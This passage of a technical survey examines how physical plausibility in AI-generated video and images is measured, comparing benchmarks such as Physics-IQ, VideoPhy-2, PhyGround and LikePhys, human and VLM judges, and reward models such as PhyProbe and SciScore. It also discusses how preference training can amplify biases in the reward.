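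The usual reply is that plausibility can depend on the prompt. The reward would then penalize only the physical violations that the prompt doesn't call for. If the user asks for a stone that floats up out of a pond, the stone may rise, but water should still run off it and ripples should still spread. This is a better standard than ignoring physics in all fantasy, because most magic looks convincing only if everything around it behaves normally.

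FIRM-Video's checklists already depend on the prompt, but its low average error can hide failures on a few unusual requests, so it is unclear how well the method handles prompts that ask for magic. A proper test would score the same video of a floating stone under a magical prompt and an ordinary one, and check that only the ordinary prompt lowers the score. It would also need to check that a generator trained on this reward still makes stones float when the prompt asks for it, but not otherwise.

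*InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that a VLM judge would pass. It tested multimodal models on simulated collisions that broke real physical laws, in some cases only for objects with a certain appearance. The models struggled to work out the altered rule from examples and apply it. An exception stated in the prompt is easier to follow than a rule that has to be inferred from examples, so the result doesn't rule out a prompt-dependent reward. But given a prompt in which stones float, the judge would still have to work out what else should change.

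A simpler approach is to let users decide how much physics matters. Flow-NRG already lets them set weights for visual quality, motion and match with the text. If physics had a separate score, someone making training data for a robot could give it a high weight, and an animator could set it to zero. With a weight of zero, the cartoon wouldn't be penalized for breaking the laws of physics, but the animator would also get no help with the parts of the scene that are supposed to look real.

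## How often do video generators break physics, and how is it measured?

The measured failure rate for physics depends on what the prompts request and on how researchers check the clips, since each method misses errors that another would catch. Researchers ask people to rate generated clips, compare the clips with films of real experiments, or test whether a generator assigns a lower likelihood to impossible events than to possible ones.

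### Comparing a clip with a real experiment

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 small filmed experiments on solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. In another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran each experiment twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras, producing 396 eight-second clips.

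A generator receives up to the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that opening if it accepts a single image. Most generators also receive a description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome. The generator then produces the next five seconds. In the domino experiment, the opening ends after the first domino has tipped but before it touches the second.

To score the result, a program marks every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next. The camera is still, so the marks show where something moves. The program then compares the marks in the generated and real clips using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area marked in both clips divided by the area marked in either. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The score has four parts:

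- Spatial IoU compares all the places where anything moved, regardless of when.
- Spatiotemporal IoU compares the marks frame by frame, so movement also has to happen at the right moment.
- Weighted spatial IoU compares how much movement each place had, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once.
- Mean squared error compares the pixels themselves, so it rises if an object changes colour, for example.

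Two real takes of the same experiment also differ slightly, with an average spatial IoU of 0.678. The overall score allows for this variation, so a second real take would score 100. The best of the eight generators tested, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 and Sora 10.0.

The team also measured visual realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, a real and a generated clip and asking which was generated. It picked out Sora's clips only 55.6% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 77.3% for VideoPoet's. Sora, the most realistic generator by this measure, had the lowest physics score. Across all eight generators, the team found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores. But with so few generators, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed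 a moderate one.

Sora's score was also low partly because it often cut to a different shot, which changes almost every pixel but has little to do with physics. Motamed and colleagues expect that it would score much higher with a still camera. One of Runway's clips is clearer evidence that a video can look realistic and still break physics. The prompt image shows a burning match about to enter a glass of water. When the flame touches the water, a candle suddenly appears and the match lights it, although every frame looks realistic.

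None of the four measures checks a physical law directly. They also treat the filmed outcome as the only correct one, so a generated clip loses points if a falling block tips left when the real one tipped right, even if both outcomes were physically possible.

### What Physics-IQ Verified corrected

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the Physics-IQ benchmark, with two of its original authors as advisers. Of the 198 clips used for scoring, 69 had unclear or incorrect prompts. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed. The new version says the ball hits the duck. The team also rewrote all the prompts in the style each generator's makers recommend, with a clearer request for a fixed camera.

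Another problem affected 59 clips, in which the program had marked movement that was not part of the experiment. For example, it marked the mechanical grabbers that released falling objects. No generator could predict how a grabber would move afterwards, so the team froze those parts of the real footage before comparing it with the generated clip.

They also changed the formula. The original score used averages over the whole benchmark, which gave less weight to experiments whose two real takes differed a lot. The new one scores each clip separately:

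s = ¼ · [ min(1, E_real / E_gen) + Σ min(1, IoU_gen / IoU_real) ]

Here E is the mean squared error, and the sum covers the three kinds of IoU. The label "gen" marks a comparison of the generated clip with the first real take, and "real" marks a comparison of the second real take with the first. If the two real takes have an IoU of 0.6 and the generated clip reaches 0.3, that term contributes 0.5. The final score is the average over all clips, multiplied by 100.

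The table shows the results published in June 2026 for six generators that start from a single image. Each figure is an average of four runs.

| Generator | Original prompts, footage and formula | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

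Wan 2.2 fell from first to third place. Removing irrelevant movement, such as that of grabbers, lowered its score more than any other generator's, so part of its lead had come from matching that movement. It was also the only generator that did worse with the new prompts.

Sora 2's score more than doubled, mainly because the new prompts reduced unwanted camera movement. Under the original procedure, it had scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release, but only 12.7 with the same prompts by April 2026. Its pixel error in April was about nine times as high as in October, which suggests that much of the fall came from camera movement rather than worse physics. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain what changed. Reports of a commercial generator's score should therefore give the test date as well as the model name.

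Scores from the two versions of Physics-IQ are not comparable, because the prompts, the real footage and the formula all differ. The original procedure gives a rough comparison over time for generators that start from one image. The best score rose from 22.8 in January 2025 to 42.8 for Sora 2 in October 2025. The highest score that Rädsch and colleagues found under the original procedure was 62.6, from a system that also uses a latent world model during generation. Developers now use the benchmark to guide their work, so some of this progress may reflect adaptation to it.

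### Asking people whether a clip is plausible

People can judge a clip without footage of the correct outcome, so human ratings can cover far more kinds of event. *VIDEOPHY-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used prompts for 197 actions, such as juggling, pole vaulting and bending an object until it breaks. Three annotators rated each clip from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt and, in a separate task where they could not see the prompt, on physical common sense. In the first VideoPhy benchmark, from 2024, annotators made both judgements together, so a poor match to the prompt could have affected how they judged the physics.

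The main result is the share of clips that passed, meaning they scored at least 4 on both ratings after the annotators' scores were averaged and rounded to the nearest whole number. Wan 2.1 did best, with 32.6% of its clips passing. CogVideoX-5B reached 25.0% and Sora 23.3%, though Sora's figure comes from only 60 clips. A physically possible clip still fails if it doesn't match the prompt, so Wan 2.1's 67% failure rate is not the share of its clips that broke physical laws.

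The benchmark also has a hard subset of 60 actions, on which Wan 2.1 passed 21.9% of the time. Bansal and colleagues selected actions for which none of CogVideoX-5B's clips had passed. This guarantees CogVideoX-5B a score of zero on the subset, and other generators' scores partly reflect how far they share its weaknesses.

Annotators also checked whether each clip followed specific physical rules. Clips broke about 40% of the rules on conservation of mass or momentum, but fewer than 20% of those on reflection or buoyancy. In one Sora clip, a frisbee rises before the thrower's hand touches it, and in one from Wan 2.1, a rock speeds up as it rolls uphill.

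Human ratings are expensive, so the team trained an automatic rater, VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, on about 50,000 of them. On new prompts, its physics scores had a correlation of 0.37 with people's scores, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.25 for VideoCon-Physics, the rater from the first VideoPhy. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in human scores. The new rater correctly predicted whether a clip would pass both tests 79.1% of the time. Because most clips fail, a rater can score high on this measure without being good at recognizing clips that pass. VideoCon-Physics reached 75.6% while missing almost all of them.

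### Limiting the annotators' bias

VideoPhy-2 relied on twelve annotators, so one tired or lenient person could affect many results. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 annotators and gave each about 13 clips. They trained the annotators, hid the names of the generators, and showed the clips in random order. They then removed annotators who gave almost everything the same score, disagreed widely with others or showed signs of inattention, which left 352. When the team randomly split the remaining annotators in half, the two groups ranked the generators almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.93.

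PhyGround's prompts state what should happen. For example, "A ball rolls across a table" becomes a prompt in which the ball also reaches the edge and falls off. This gives annotators a clear standard and prevents a generator from avoiding the difficult part. But a generator could do well by depicting an outcome it would not have predicted, whereas Physics-IQ requires it to predict the outcome.

Annotators rated each clip from 1 to 5 on its match with the prompt, the order of events, and whether objects stayed the same. They also rated how well it followed two to four relevant physical laws from a list of 13. The overall score gives equal weight to the general ratings and the physical laws. In results published in May 2026, Google's Veo 3.1 and the larger version of Wan 2.2 tied for first among eight generators with 3.28. Veo was better at fluids (3.65 against 3.18), and Wan was slightly better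 at solid objects (3.23 against 3.12). LTX-2 scored lowest, with 2.56.

Lin and colleagues also trained an automatic judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the human ratings. Its average scores for Veo 3.1's clips, which it had not seen in training, differed from people's by 3.3%, while the scores Gemini 3.1 Pro gave as a judge differed by 16.6%. But this measure compares averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that gave every clip the average human score would have no error on this measure, even though it couldn't tell good clips from bad ones.

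### A plausible clip can still ignore the prompt

Some physical properties, such as an object's weight or a liquid's thickness, are not visible in a starting image. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators follow such properties when the prompt states them. They took 80 starting images from robot recordings and wrote an ordinary prompt for each. For 30 of the images, they added a second prompt with an unexpected property. One of these prompts says the liquid in an ordinary teapot is as thick as molasses. The image and task stay the same, but the liquid should now pour slowly.

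The October 2026 study covers 439 clips from four generators. Annotators separately rated how plausible the visible events were, from 1 to 4, and judged whether the robot completed its task. For the second kind of prompt, they also rated how well the result showed the stated property, again from 1 to 4. They found at least one physical error in 333 clips (76%).

Of the 119 clips meant to show an unexpected property, 47 looked mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those did not show the property. All four generators showed the thick tea pouring like ordinary tea. Of the 28 clips that did show the property, 15 looked physically implausible. In one, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stays in place, but the robot's hand passes through it.

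A clip can also look plausible because almost nothing happens. MAGI, one of the four generators, often left the robot nearly still. It had the highest average plausibility on these prompts, 3.10, but completed only 6.7% of the tasks. MAGI produced 21 of the 34 plausible clips that ignored the property, but even among the other three generators, 13 of 26 plausible clips ignored it. A reward based only on plausibility could teach a generator to avoid movement.

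Milkey and colleagues also compared ten VLM judges with the annotators. When asked directly whether a clip was plausible, many did little better than chance. Asking about specific errors, such as objects vanishing or passing through each other, helped most of them. When asked this way, Qwen3-VL-32B gave a plausible clip a better score than an implausible one about 75% of the time on ordinary prompts, up from 55%. It remained poor at judging whether a clip followed the stated property, at 57%.

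### Testing a generator without watching its clips

All these methods evaluate finished clips, so poor picture quality or camera movement can affect the result. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a generator assigns a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one. It uses pairs of simulated clips that look alike, but one clip in each pair breaks a physical law. The pairs cover 12 scenarios, including a dropped ball, a pendulum, waving cloth and a moving shadow.

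Like Diffusion-DPO, the method uses the error in predicting noise as a substitute for probability. It adds identical noise to both clips and averages the generator's error over ten noise levels. A pair counts as a mistake when the average error on the possible clip is at least as large as on the impossible one. The score is the percentage of pairs counted as mistakes, and guessing would give 50%.

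The best of 12 open generators, HunyuanVideo, made mistakes in 43.6% of pairs. Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX 1.5 followed with 43.8%, and AnimateDiff had the highest error rate, 60.8%. Larger models generally did better, but six generators were wrong more than 80% of the time on waving cloth, much worse than guessing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible motion is easier to predict. The prediction error therefore also depends on how complicated a clip is, even when the two clips look alike.

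The team then had people rate clips made by the same generators. LikePhys ranked pairs of generators in the same order as people did about 72% of the time. VideoPhy-2's automatic rater did so only about 46% of the time, which is worse than chance and another reason not to rely on it alone. LikePhys scores also had almost no correlation with aesthetic quality. But LikePhys needs access to a generator's noise predictions, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as Veo or Sora.

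### One falling ball, three verdicts

Suppose someone asks a generator for a video of a ball dropped from 1.25 metres. A real ball speeds up until it lands, after about half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames per second. In the generated clip, the ball falls correctly for nine frames, then slows down and lands gently after 27 frames in total. Both balls follow the same vertical line and stop where they land.

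This clip would score fairly well on Physics-IQ. The spatial IoU is 1, because both balls pass through the same places. If the ball marks the same number of pixels in every frame, the weighted IoU is about 0.56, since the slow ball spends longer near the ground. The spatiotemporal IoU is about 0.33, because the balls are in the same place in only nine of the 27 frames with movement. The average of the three is 0.63, well above the typical score of current generators, even though the clip breaks the law of gravity. A clip with a perfect fall and a drifting camera could score much lower.

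With VideoPhy-2, the result would depend on whether the three annotators noticed that the ball landed 0.4 seconds late. The clip matches its prompt, so only the physics rating matters. If they rated it 4, 4 and 3, the average would round to 4 and the clip would pass, but if they rated it 4, 3 and 3, the average would round to 3 and it would fail.

Instead of using this clip, LikePhys would show the generator one simulated ball that speeds up and another that moves impossibly, and record which one the generator predicts better. A generator could pass this test and still produce the slow ball. HunyuanVideo, which had the lowest error rate overall, was wrong on 51.7% of the ball-drop pairs, about the same as guessing.

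### How far the scores can be compared

The benchmarks disagree on which generator is best. Wan 2.2 ties for first place on PhyGround and comes third on Physics-IQ Verified. On PhysicsLENS, it averaged 1.83 out of 4 for plausibility on the ordinary versions of the 30 paired prompts, the lowest of the four generators, compared with 2.62 for HunyuanVideo 1.5. PhysicsLENS uses only robot scenes, which involve a lot of contact between objects, and the tests may have used different versions or settings of Wan 2.2. A developer choosing a generator for robot training would learn little from its rank on a general benchmark.

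The scores also can't be converted into one another. A Physics-IQ score of 35 means partial overlap with real footage, whereas 33% on VideoPhy-2 is the share of clips that passed. Results from the first VideoPhy can't be compared with those from VideoPhy-2 because the prompts, the rating scale and the way people judged physics all changed. VideoPhy-2's published scores date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence about the generators of late 2026.

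The results agree better on which kinds of physics are difficult. On PhyGround, the eight generators averaged 3.24 for light and shadow, 3.08 for fluids and 2.79 for solid objects. Average error rates on LikePhys follow the same order, at 42% for shadows, 48% for fluids and 52% for rigid objects. Bansal and colleagues also found that reflections were among the generators' strengths and momentum was among their main weaknesses. A generator can learn a lot about how shadows and reflections look from a single image, but how objects move after a collision is only visible over time.

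## Can people and reward models tell when an image or video is physically wrong?

A preference label can reflect a physical error only if the judge noticed it. Trained annotators who examine generated clips closely find errors in most of them. Ordinary viewers miss many errors, and vision-language models miss even more when asked a general question about a single clip.

### What trained annotators find

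*Physion-Eval*, published in March 2026, starts from real footage of clear physical processes. The team chose 1,734 third-person clips involving motion, heat or light, and 752 first-person clips of people working in kitchens. Five generators then produced their own versions of each clip from its first frame and a caption.

Ninety annotators with degrees in subjects such as physics and engineering examined the videos. Two of them reviewed each video independently, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. For every error, they recorded the time to a tenth of a second, the type and a written explanation. The dataset contains 10,990 of these errors. The table shows the percentage of each generator's videos with at least one error.

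| Generator | Third-person videos | First-person videos |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8 | 96.4 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2 | 96.6 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| Average | 83.3 | 93.5 |

Wan 2.2 had the lowest error rate in first-person videos but the second highest in third-person ones. The team suggest, but did not test, that many commercial generators prioritize cinematic looks, which helps less in first-person scenes, where objects have to stay stable.

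The averages apply to scenes that the team chose because something physical happens in them, so they are weak evidence about a video of someone talking to the camera. They also include errors other than broken laws of motion. One of the most common is an abrupt change in an object's texture or fine detail between frames, so a video could fail because of a flickering tablecloth. The annotators examined only generated videos, so we don't know how often they would have found an "error" in real footage.

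### What ordinary viewers notice

In a separate test, 16 untrained people watched clips in random order, half of them real and half generated. They marked a clip as unrealistic only if they saw a clear error. The team had selected generated clips with clear physical errors, and no viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene. The viewers made more than 12,000 judgements.

*Physion-Eval* measures how well they told the clips apart with a statistic called Youden's J:

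J = share of real clips judged realistic − share of flawed clips judged realistic

A viewer who guesses or calls everything realistic gets a J of 0%, and a perfect judge gets 100%. The viewers' J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% on third-person clips, depending on the generator, and from 48.4% to 61.8% on first-person clips.

The lower figures allow for many misses, although the team describe this as reliable detection. If viewers accept 90% of real clips, a J of 24.9% means they also accept 65% of the flawed ones, and a J of 61.8% means they accept 28%. The viewers and the trained annotators had different clips and tasks, so the study does not directly show how much training helps. Viewers would probably do worse on a full range of errors, because this test included only clips with clear errors.

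Viewers were generally best at spotting errors in solid objects that move or change shape, and worse with light and heat. They also noticed errors more often in fast events than in slow ones, perhaps partly because generators make larger mistakes when a scene changes quickly.

Earlier research on still images fits these results. *PHYPROBE* (2026), which introduces an automatic score for physical errors, concludes from studies by Nightingale and colleagues that people reliably detect only obvious violations and overlook subtle ones. Those studies covered manipulated photographs, shadows and reflections, and synthetic faces. They are only indirect evidence about motion, because spotting a wrong shadow in a photograph is different from noticing that something falls at the wrong speed.

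People also disagree about how serious an error is. In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) had students rate 50 generated videos from 1 to 5 on objects, actions, physics and overall quality, with three ratings per video. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), was lowest for physics at 0.54, compared with 0.59 for objects, 0.60 for overall quality and 0.64 for actions. With only 50 videos, chance could explain some of these gaps, but physics also had the lowest agreement on a second measure. The team noticed that ratings were more scattered for videos that broke physical laws, where physics labels matter most.

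A reward model can still learn something from such labels. Suppose two clips look equally good, but one contains an error that 35% of annotators notice. If those annotators choose the correct clip and the rest choose at random, the correct clip wins 67.5% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model would score it 0.73 points higher. Now suppose the flawed clip is glossier, and 80% of the annotators who miss the error prefer it. The correct clip then wins only 48% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the flawed one slightly higher.

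### How VLM judges fail

*Physion-Eval* also tested ten vision-language models as judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The highest J was 19.1% on third-person clips and 9.8% on first-person clips. The judges called most generated clips realistic, even when the errors were obvious. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the flawed third-person clips and 90.1% of the flawed first-person ones.

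When the team gave Gemini 3.0 Pro ten frames per second instead of one, its J on Kling's third-person clips fell from 13.7% to 8.1%. This suggests that the judges' poor scores are not simply due to receiving too few frames to catch fast events. Having GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reason at greater length raised J by about two points at most. The team suspect that the models' image encoders lose brief visual details, which later reasoning in words cannot recover.

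When asked for explanations, the judges often gave the wrong time for an error and described things that were not in the video. In one clip, a piece of ice sprays water for no visible reason and grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong time and attributed the error to a shadow that did not exist. In another, basketballs under a hydraulic press shatter between 2.7 and 5.8 seconds instead of springing back. Gemini 3.0 Pro placed the error between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and described the balls turning into a paper-thin mesh.

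It still correctly judged the basketball clip unrealistic, so a reward based only on verdicts would count this as a success. The team selected these examples, so they do not show how often explanations are wrong.

The judges may have done poorly on the J test partly because they were asked only whether the behaviour in a clip looked realistic. In Milkey and colleagues' robot tests, described in the previous section, most judges improved when the question named specific errors, such as objects vanishing.

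Pothiraj and colleagues developed this approach further. In their method, a VLM turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions about objects, actions and physics. If the prompt describes a grabber dropping a ball onto a pillow, the questions might ask whether there is a ball, whether the grabber releases it, and whether the pillow compresses on impact. If the answer to one question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as a no, so the judge never has to assess the fall of a missing ball. The score is the share of questions answered yes.

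The VLMs wrote good questions but often answered them wrongly. The next table shows how often two models' answers matched people's answers on 30 videos. Random answers would match 50% of the time.

| Judge | Objects | Actions | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6% | 59.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.4% | 63.4% | 64.6% |

GPT-5.5 is newer than the GPT model in *Physion-Eval*, but it also answered yes too often. In one video, smoke from burning paper shoots out sideways. GPT-5.5 described it as rising with a slight drift, as smoke normally does. It may have answered from general knowledge about smoke instead of from the footage.

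The method's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with people's overall ratings when GPT-5.5 answered the questions, and 0.80 when humans answered them. The human answers cover only 30 videos, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but it suggests that automatic judges are limited more by missing what is in the video than by the questions they are given.

VLM judges do better when they compare two clips. In a *PHYPROBE* test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was shown a real clip and a generated one with the same opening frame, and had to choose the more physically consistent. It chose the real clip 95.2% of the time. A judge that calls almost everything realistic cannot give that answer when it has to pick one of two clips, but it may recognise the generated clip by its appearance rather than its physics. When both clips were generated from the same prompt, Gemini's accuracy was 70.5%.

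### A reward trained on physical errors

*PHYPROBE*, by a team at NVIDIA, the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute, introduces a score called PhyProbe. It rates a single video from 0, for no violation of physics, to 1, for a severe one, without using the prompt. An existing video encoder with two billion parameters turns each of 48 frames, about three seconds of video, into a list of numbers. PhyProbe takes the average, spread and maximum of each number across the frames. A small network with one million parameters, the only part that is trained, then converts these into the score.

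The training data contain 371,000 pairs of videos from seven datasets and provide three kinds of signal:

- Rankings record which of two videos has the worse violation, and the network learns them with the Bradley-Terry formula. Some pairs contain a real and a generated video, and others contain two generated ones. Two real videos count as a tie.
- Ratings come from people who scored plausibility from 1 to 5, or from the size, duration and position of faults marked in the picture. Training pulls PhyProbe's score towards a converted version of each rating.
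- Anchors fix the ends of the scale, with real videos at 0 and clearly impossible ones at 1.

The training loss combines the three:

L = L_ranking + 10 · L_rating + 100 · L_anchor

The team converts human ratings into targets on the assumption that people overlook small violations. A video rated 5 gets a target of 0, but one rated 4 already gets 0.5, and ratings of 3, 2 and 1 get 0.67, 0.83 and 1. With evenly spaced targets, accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 6.1 points across all four of the team's physics tests.

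The next table shows how often each judge picked the more physically consistent video. The correct choice is the real video if the pair includes one, or the video that people rated as more plausible if both are generated. The V-JEPA 2 baseline scores a video by how badly the latent world model predicts it.

| Judge | Real and generated, same opening frame | Real and generated, unrelated scenes | Both generated, same prompt | Both generated, unrelated scenes |
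|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyProbe | 98.0% | 98.9% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 86.2% | 70.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.3% | 89.0% | 61.8% | 74.5% |
| VideoScore2 | 68.7% | 60.6% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 prediction error | 33.3% | 49.0% | 46.3% | 45.5% |

PhyProbe's accuracy of 98% or more on pairs of one real and one generated video is weak evidence that it recognises physical errors, because a program that detected the typical texture of generated video would do just as well. Pairs in which both videos are generated are a better test. PhyProbe scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of these pairs and lower on the other.

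PhyProbe's results on generated pairs also depend heavily on training with similar data. The test videos for the last column come from the same prompts and generators as VideoFeedback2, one of the training datasets. When the team left that dataset out of training, accuracy dropped from 75.2% to 58.0%. The pairs with the same prompt come from VideoPhy-2, and accuracy on them fell from 66.1% to 58.3% when the team left out the VideoPhy-2 training data. PhyProbe may therefore do only somewhat better than chance when it compares generated videos from an unfamiliar source.

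Another experiment suggests that detecting generated video and judging plausibility are partly separate skills. Removing the anchors lowered PhyProbe's accuracy at telling real from generated videos of unrelated scenes from 98.9% to 68.7%, but raised its correlation with people's plausibility ratings from 0.29 to 0.36 on one set of ratings and from 0.60 to 0.66 on the other.

PhyProbe's summary of a video may also limit what it can detect, because the average, spread and maximum do not depend on the order of the frames. Unless the encoder records that order in each frame's numbers, a video of a breaking plate would get the same score when played backwards. The team acknowledge that PhyProbe can miss very brief violations and give high violation scores to real videos with unusual movement.

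### Physics or picture quality?

PhyProbe also predicts which videos people like, although it was not trained on general preference labels. On MonetBench, a set of human choices about video quality, it agreed with people 72.7% of the time with ties included. VisionReward and VideoReward, which were trained on general preferences, reached 68.2% and 56.1%. On 295 pairs from recent image-to-video generators, PhyProbe reached 62.7% and VideoReward 51.5%. VideoReward did better on VideoGen-RewardBench, its own team's benchmark, with 73.6% against PhyProbe's 65.3% when ties are left out.

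One explanation is that people care about physics, so their preferences already contain information about it. Pothiraj and colleagues provide some support, since overall quality in their human ratings correlated more strongly with physics (0.85) than with actions (0.66) or objects (0.44). However, the prompts came from a physics benchmark, and annotators rated physics and overall quality on the same page. A poor overall impression could have lowered the physics rating as easily as poor physics could have lowered the overall rating.

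The other explanation is that PhyProbe and general preference both track overall picture quality. A generator that produces blurry, unstable hands probably also produces hands that pass through cups. A score that only detected the blur would then predict both which video people prefer and which has worse physics.

PhyProbe's training data make this plausible, because they count local blurring and inconsistent style as faults, and some of the ratings come from visible flaws in the picture. On VideoGen-RewardBench, PhyProbe also predicts people's judgements of visual quality almost as well as their judgements of motion (63.2% and 65.9%). A score that measured only errors in movement should do much worse on visual quality, unless the two kinds of fault usually occur together.

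Visual quality and physical plausibility do not always occur together. On Physics-IQ, Sora's clips were the hardest to tell from real footage but had the lowest physics score, and LikePhys scores had almost no correlation with aesthetic quality. Both results compare whole generators, though, so they provide little evidence about the two clips in a preference pair.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change only the physics. *PHYPROBE* describes such a test, with picture quality, scene, prompt and generator held fixed, but its team reports knowing of no benchmark with reliable human labels that allows it.

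Researchers could use a simulator to make videos of a ball falling under normal gravity and under half gravity, with a sharp and a blurred version of each. One group of people would choose the videos they prefer, and another would judge which look physically possible. PhyProbe and a general preference reward would score the same four videos.

If people's preferences depend on correct physics, they should favour normal gravity when both videos are equally sharp, and the preference reward should score that video higher. If people and the reward respond mainly to picture quality, blur should lower their scores and gravity should make little difference. Both effects could be present, and the experiment would then show how large each one is.

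Reversed footage would be an easier first test. Playing a video of melting ice backwards leaves each frame as sharp as before, but the water freezes for no reason. A reward model that gives both versions the same score cannot be detecting this kind of impossibility.

### Scientific errors in still images

*Science-T2I* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a controlled test for still images. Each prompt implies a visible result without stating it, such as "an unripe apple". A generator makes one image from a description of the correct result, "a green apple", and another from a tempting mistake, "a red apple". Experts check the pair. A judge receives the original prompt and must choose the correct image. Both images are generated, so the judge can't find the answer by looking for a real image.

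The prompts cover 16 tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. The test set has 227 prompts with simple backgrounds and 227 with busier scenes. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct image.

| Judge | Simple backgrounds | Busier scenes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP | 54.7% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o mini with step-by-step reasoning | 75.0% | 77.2% |
| Ten people with science or engineering degrees | 87.0% | 86.0% |
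| SciScore, CLIP-H after training on these tasks | 93.1% | 91.2% |

Li and colleagues explain that CLIP tends to match a prompt with its usual surface associations. For example, it places "an unripe apple" closer to a red apple than to a green one, presumably because most apples in its training images were red. PickScore and HPS v2 both adapt CLIP, so they started with this weakness. CLIP-H's result does not show how well the two models would do, because training them on human choices could have reduced the problem or made it worse.

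SciScore shows that a reward model of this type can learn to recognise scientific errors when the training pairs isolate them. It is a version of CLIP-H trained on more than 20,000 pairs with two objectives. The first raises the score of the correct image above that of the wrong one for the original prompt. The second trains the network to match each image with its own description, which makes it more sensitive to small visual differences. Adding the second objective raised accuracy on busier scenes from 89.0% to 91.2%.

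Most of SciScore's errors are on tasks that need knowledge of a particular subject, such as which metal produces which flame colour. It does better when one rule applies to everything, such as that objects float without gravity. The test uses the same 16 tasks as the training data, so SciScore's high accuracy is weak evidence that it can detect other kinds of errors in images.

The team also used SciScore to train FLUX.1[dev], an open image generator. They first fine-tuned it on the correct images, then had it produce two images per prompt and used DPO to train it to prefer the one with the higher SciScore. On simple backgrounds, the average SciScore rose from 23.56 to 28.52. The original generator scored 32.85 when the prompt stated the correct result, so training closed 53% of the gap between 23.56 and 32.85. This is the "over 50%" improvement in the paper's abstract, though the score rose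 by only 21%. On busier scenes, training closed 38% of the gap. The team used SciScore for both training and evaluation, so part of the gain may reflect SciScore's own mistakes.

Without the first stage, training against SciScore brought no improvement. Li and colleagues explain that both images were then usually wrong, so choosing the better one taught the generator little. They argue that such phenomena were missing from the generator's pretraining data. But in their own tests of 18 generators, scores were about 35 points higher on a 100-point scale when the prompt described the correct result. This suggests that the generators could often draw the correct result but rarely did so when they had to infer it from the prompt.

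Preference training can reinforce a correct image only if the generator sometimes produces one for that prompt. Two images per prompt may include a correct one too rarely. If one image in 20 were correct, a pair would include a correct image about 10% of the time, and a group of 16 would do so 56% of the time. So although training on pairs failed, a method such as GRPO might still work with larger groups, provided the reward is higher for the correct image.

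## What does training on general preferences do to motion and physics?

Suppose a generator is equally likely to answer a prompt with a glossy but physically impossible clip, which has a reward of 1, or a plain but physically correct clip, which has a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the ideal solution from the first section makes the impossible clip e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, times as likely as the correct one. Its probability rises from 50% to about 88%.

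Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point lead means about 73% of judges prefer the glossy clip. Training with β = 1 would reproduce that split in the output. Any smaller β exaggerates it, because training raises the judges' odds to the power 1/β. In the previous section's example, 52% of annotators chose a glossy clip with a physical error over a correct one. With β = 0.1, the flawed clip would appear 69% of the time. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but it moves in this direction, so it can turn a small bias in the reward into a large one in the output.

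The bias can come from the labels, if people favour the wrong clip, or from a reward model that incorrectly scores clips people would judge correctly. Training can also push the generator towards unusual clips for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Each problem needs a different remedy.

### Annotators favour clips that barely move

The best-documented bias is towards little motion. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found in *DenseDPO* that annotators often preferred a clean, nearly static clip to one that showed the requested movement but had distorted limbs or flicker. They compare this to the bias towards long answers in text.

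In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on public preference data and found a related pattern. The model's visual quality scores had a strong negative correlation with the amount of movement in a clip. This could happen even if people don't dislike movement, because a judge who only penalises mistakes would still choose slower clips more often, as they usually have fewer.

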